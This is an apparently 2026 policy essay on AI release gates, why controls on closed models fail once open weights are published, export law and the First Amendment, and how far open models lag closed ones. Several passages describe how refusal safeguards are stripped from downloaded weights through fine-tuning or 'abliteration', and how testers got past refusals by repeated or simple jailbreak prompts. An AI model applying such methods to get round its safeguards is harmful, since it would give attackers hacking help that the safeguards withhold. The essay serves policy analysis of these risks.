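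A law that gives officials a deadline to block a release needs to say what happens if they miss it. American drug regulation might offer a useful example. A company may begin a human trial 30 days after filing its plans unless the Food and Drug Administration puts the trial on hold, and the agency must explain a hold in writing. Under a similar rule for AI, the developer could launch if officials missed their deadline. An overworked agency might then fail to block a dangerous model, so the law could allow one extension with a judge's approval.

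annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a fixed waiting period for use inside the company, before any public release. The developer would file a digital fingerprint of the weights with an auditor, and could then use the model only for safety testing for perhaps 10 days, rising over time to as many as 90. The fingerprint would prevent the company from testing one version and using another. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named version early, for instance to counter another model that was already causing damage. The legislature or a standards body would later confirm or revoke that permission.

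Finally, the developer needs a fast appeal. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's blacklisting in March, and the dispute was still in court in November. A frontier model could lose most of its commercial value in that time. A statute could require a court to rule within two or three weeks and make the block expire if the court missed that deadline. It would also have to specify how much judges should defer to the agency's technical findings. If they deferred completely, the appeal would be a formality, but few judges could evaluate an exploit, so the court would probably need an independent expert. The court would also have to consider whether a ban on publishing weights was constitutional, because the constitution limits the government's power to stop people from publishing.

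## Why controls on closed models do not reach released open weights

On 27 July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model better at hacking than the previous best open-weight one. Eight days later, White House staff told AI companies that the new framework for reviewing models before release would not cover open-weight models. According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Such a restriction would have had little effect anyway, because nobody can switch off the copies that other people have already downloaded. In this year's other cases, American officials sent their orders and requests to a company that could switch a model off.

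### Why the framework leaves out open models

The White House has not explained the exemption publicly. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that it applies to open models from American companies such as Nvidia, and presents it as an attempt to make AI safe without slowing innovation. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute, suggested another motive, that the administration feared domination by a few closed companies more than it feared Chinese competition. According to Mitchell, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Bessent, Lutnick and Trump the week before the briefing, so the company had a chance to make its case.

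Officials told the companies they might later extend the framework to open-weight models. Xinhua, China's state news agency, relayed reports that an exempt model could face review if its abilities jumped. The disclaimer allows this because it protects open models only after release.

An extension would still miss the strongest open-weight models, which are Chinese. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios, referring to models from Moonshot and Alibaba. American companies cooperate because they want to stay on good terms with their government, and Moonshot has much less reason to cooperate. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thought the framework might even help Chinese open-source companies. Their American competitors with closed models would face a review that the Chinese companies would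 not.

Before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, officials knew roughly what the model could do and when it would be public, but they had no authority over a company in Beijing. Moonshot had announced that it would release the weights at the end of July. Forkast reports that American and British government testers published a preliminary assessment on 23 July, four days before the release, and that the model's safeguards had failed to stop it from carrying out offensive hacking tasks. CAISI measured Kimi K3's score at 32% on ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test on which OpenAI had compared GPT-5.6 with Mythos Preview. The previous best open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, had scored 24%.

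### Hosted models and downloaded copies

Suppose a criminal wants a model to help him break into a hospital's network. If the model is closed, he needs an account. The provider can refuse him one or block his requests. If it finds the attack in its logs later, it can ban him and pass the evidence to the police. A government can start all of this by contacting one company.

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model instead has no account for the developer to ban. The only logs are on his own machine, and he won't install a classifier that blocks him. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concludes that developers permanently lose these controls when they publish the weights.

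One safeguard remains in the released weights: the model's training to refuse harmful requests. A criminal can remove it in at least two ways. He can train the model a little further on examples in which it answers such requests. He can also compare the model's internal activity when it refuses with its activity when it complies, find the pattern associated with refusal, and edit the weights to suppress it. People upload the modified models, often called "abliterated" models, so other criminals don't have to repeat the work.

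In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China estimated that removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, Z.AI's newer model, would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. Often the safeguards don't need to be removed. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, but AISI had a similar experience with other open models. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 evidently did not produce robust safeguards.

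Officials trying to stop the attack on the hospital would have trouble finding anyone they could order to end it. They could ask the developer to delete its official files, but other people's copies would keep working, as they did after Italy's order against DeepSeek. They could tell Hugging Face to remove the model, but the criminal could get it from a site in another country. He could stop the attack himself, but officials would need to find him before they could order him to do so.

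Even law-abiding companies may not know which model they are using. The two House committees point out that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that do not disclose its origin. They compare this with the Huawei and ZTE equipment in American phone networks, which Congress set aside $5 billion to remove. That equipment is easier for inspectors to find than a renamed model, because it is physical.

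The attacker does need hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, far more than a laptop has. But he can rent that much, and using an open model is inexpensive. When AISI ran models through long simulated attacks, a run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

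These abilities are already useful to attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 analysed Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each. The House committees cite public reports that an intruder who breached several large South Korean banks in the autumn used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If the intruder ran a private copy of the model, no AI company could have cut off access.

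### Published software and free speech

American export law largely excludes anything already public. Under 15 C.F.R. 734.7, the Export Administration Regulations do not apply to unclassified software or technology that someone has "published", meaning made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on an open website is enough. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have used this exclusion to challenge the June order. The exclusion fits open-weight models better than Fable 5, whose weights Anthropic never published.

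The exclusion for published models may not cover every model that people call open. GLM-5.2 has an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy the model and pass it on. If a licence limited who could receive the files, it would be harder to call the model published. The exclusion would probably still apply if a licence only required large businesses to pay, as some recent Chinese ones do, because that restricts use more than distribution.

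The Commerce Department can narrow the exclusion by regulation. In 2020 it did so for files that can directly instruct a machine to make gun parts, and those files remain under export control even after someone posts them online. It could try the same with the weights of models above some level of hacking ability. That might deter an American company from publishing, but it would not retrieve copies people already have.

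A rule like that would also face a constitutional challenge. Harvard Law Review connects the exclusion for published software with the First Amendment's protection of free access to information, and courts have applied the amendment to code before. In the 1990s the government required a licence to put encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction imposed before anyone has spoken. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but added that national security could sometimes outweigh that protection. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld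 an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the government may regulate what code does if it isn't trying to suppress what the code expresses.

Weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. People write and read source code, whereas weights are billions of numbers produced by training that mean little to a reader. The government could rely on *Corley* and argue that it was restricting only what the numbers do. A developer could reply that researchers publish weights to share their findings, and that requiring a licence before publication is still a prior restraint. The losing side would very likely appeal as far as the Supreme Court.

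The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the only American rule that would have controlled model weights, exempted any model whose weights were already published. It required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted those weaker than the best open model, since anyone could already download something at least as capable. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send a powerful model's weights to one company in India, but would not have needed one to publish the same weights to the whole world. The Biden administration accepted this because it judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks at that time. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, and said it had "stifled American innovation".

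### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap in the controls would matter much less if open-weight models were five years behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 130. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

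Other measurements show longer lags, especially for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, compares GLM-5.3 with closed models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a test on three simulated networks with stronger defences than those AISI used earlier.

| Measurement | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
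|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro at release |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | About 5 months, from Mythos 5's launch to Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights |

Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. A developer can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably more accurate. None of these figures include models that companies have built but not released.

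The December result is the most important one for release controls. In June the US government considered Mythos 5 too dangerous for any foreigner to use without a licence. Five months later, anyone could download a model that performed about as well on AISI's three networks. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network, and simulated networks are easier to attack than a real company with people watching for intruders. Still, at least one open model now appears to have repeated the large jumps in hacking ability that closed models made in the spring. AISI had warned in July that it could not predict whether this would happen.

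### How much time a release gate buys

Suppose a government delays the public release of a closed model by D days, and somebody publishes weights of comparable ability L days after the delay begins. The public gets the ability from whichever model is released first, so the delay withholds it for at most the smaller of D and L.

The table applies this to several gates. The first three rows use an assumed lag of 64 days, as for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the fourth uses six months, which is closer to the estimates for hacking.

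| Gate | D | L | Ability withheld for at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6's limited preview | 13 days | 64 days | 13 days |
| Review under the signed executive order | 30 days | 64 days | 30 days |
| Review under the dropped draft | 90 days | 64 days | 64 days |
| The same 90-day review, with a longer lag | 90 days | 180 days | 90 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview, never opened to the public | No end date | About 5 months | About 5 months |

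The last row uses Fasano and colleagues' judgement that GLM-5.3 is similarly good at building complete attacks. Anthropic had expected such models to become widely available in 6 to 12 months, so defenders had slightly less time than it expected.

A gate shorter than the lag between closed and comparable open models therefore delays attackers for about as long as it lasts. Once a comparable open model is available, a longer gate adds no protection against anyone who can run that model, and it mainly inconveniences people who follow the rules. The same limit applies to the safeguard classifiers on a public model such as Fable 5. They withhold the model's hacking abilities from ordinary users for as long as it is on sale, so they are effectively a gate with no end date. But they can keep those abilities from a determined attacker only until a comparable open model appears.

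The calculation treats D and L as independent, which may be too pessimistic. Suppose an open developer needs 64 days of access to a closed model's answers to copy its abilities through distillation. A 30-day gate would then push the open model back from day 64 to day 94, so the gate would withhold the ability for its full 30 days. If the developer instead develops the same abilities through its own research, the gate doesn't slow it.

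The value of the extra time depends on what defenders do with it. Project Glasswing's head start was enough for Mozilla, but most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers still had no known patch when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

### The case for open weights

Washington cannot switch off a model once its weights are released. This makes open weights hard to control, but it is also a reason people want them, since a foreign hospital or ministry can depend on them more safely. Customers who had built on Fable 5 lost it overnight in June because of a dispute they had no part in. Lawfare reports that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model that any business could download and run without regard to borders. The day after that, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Qwen.

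AISI, which takes the dangers of open models seriously, lists other advantages. An organisation can run an open model on its own servers without sending confidential data to anyone, adapt it to a particular job, and keep using it after the developer has stopped supporting it. Researchers need weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's own. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) adds examples of projects that no large company was likely to pay for, such as speech models for te reo Māori and a phone app that diagnoses diseased cassava leaves for East African farmers who have no phone signal.

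Defenders also benefit from open weights. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can protect against millions more. He has a commercial interest in open models, which his company distributes, but he is also speaking from its experience of the attack. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, responds that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can, so the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities".

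Papadatos's argument applies to only a few models. A cassava app doesn't need the ability to take over a Linux server, so a limit on the most capable open releases would not affect most of Mozilla's examples. It would hurt organisations that want to run near-frontier models privately, and make them more dependent on a few American companies. That harm grows each time a government shuts down a hosted model without a good explanation.

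### What governments and developers can still control

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The R Street Institute thinks export controls work only where the chokepoints are physical. Most of the remaining options target something other than the published weights.

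According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API in late October and promised the weights by 4 November. In that interval, Moonshot could still have decided to withhold the weights, and a government with authority over the company could have blocked their release. China has that authority, but its draft export controls would give open-weight releases an automatic licence.

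The United States could review American open-weight models, but at present it would gain little. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, nearly four weeks after the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro. L in the calculation above was therefore already zero, and a 30-day review of Ergo would not have kept any general ability from anyone. A review would make more sense if an American open model took the lead, or if one had a particular dangerous skill that Chinese models lacked.

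**Filtering the training data.** Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes an unusually clear test of data filtering. Moonshot noticed that the model got better at hacking as training continued, although nobody was deliberately teaching it to hack. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and compared the resulting model with a version trained on everything. Each version received a program with a recently disclosed flaw, the program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program.

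The unfiltered version of Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81.0%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Kimi K3 had solved 33%. Filtering therefore reduced the improvement over Kimi K3 from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth. These are Moonshot's own figures on its own test, but AISI's comparison with Mythos 5 also suggests that plenty of ability remained. General skill with software apparently carries over to a large extent into attacking it. Filtering may work better against biological weapons, where an attacker needs specialised facts that a model is less likely to learn from ordinary coding data.

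Moonshot also said that it did not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If open developers always waited until stronger closed models were public, delaying a closed model would also delay the open models that follow it, but no law requires Moonshot to wait.

**Pressure on hosting sites and clouds.** Because the largest models need expensive servers, most businesses use a copy that someone else runs. That host can screen requests and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. Axios reported that in 2025 the Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Liability would push cautious hosts to add safeguards or drop the models. It would not affect criminals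 who run a model on their own hardware or use a careless host abroad.

A general ban would be harder to enforce. In July, Uko (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that officials had returned to the idea after Kimi K3's launch, but that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. Officials had also considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts American companies' dealings with listed firms. Z.AI is already on the list under its other name, Zhipu, but it still published GLM-5.3, and Americans still used the model.

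Limits on chips and distillation are meant to delay or weaken the next open model. Chips are easier to control than files because they are physical objects that pass through a few factories. The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again with the November rule on rented computing power, but enforcement is imperfect. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips and of distilling Fable to improve Kimi K3.

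Developers of closed models can themselves make distillation harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes how Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a trick that had helped outsiders extract the model's reasoning. If such measures work, they lengthen L, and every safeguard on a closed model stays useful for longer. They do not affect Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is already out. An essay in Just Security similarly argues that export controls in general can gain time but cannot determine who leads once innovation spreads through open releases.

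**Bans on official use.** Zhou counts procurement bans among the measures Washington has pursued in place of a general ban. A government can enforce these fairly well because it controls its own purchases, but it first has to learn which products contain a Chinese model. The House committees therefore want better information about which models are running on American systems, and a competitive American open-weight alternative. Both would reduce the risk that an agency relies on a model with hidden flaws or a supplier that answers to Beijing, but they wouldn't stop an attacker, who doesn't follow procurement rules and could use the American alternative just as easily.
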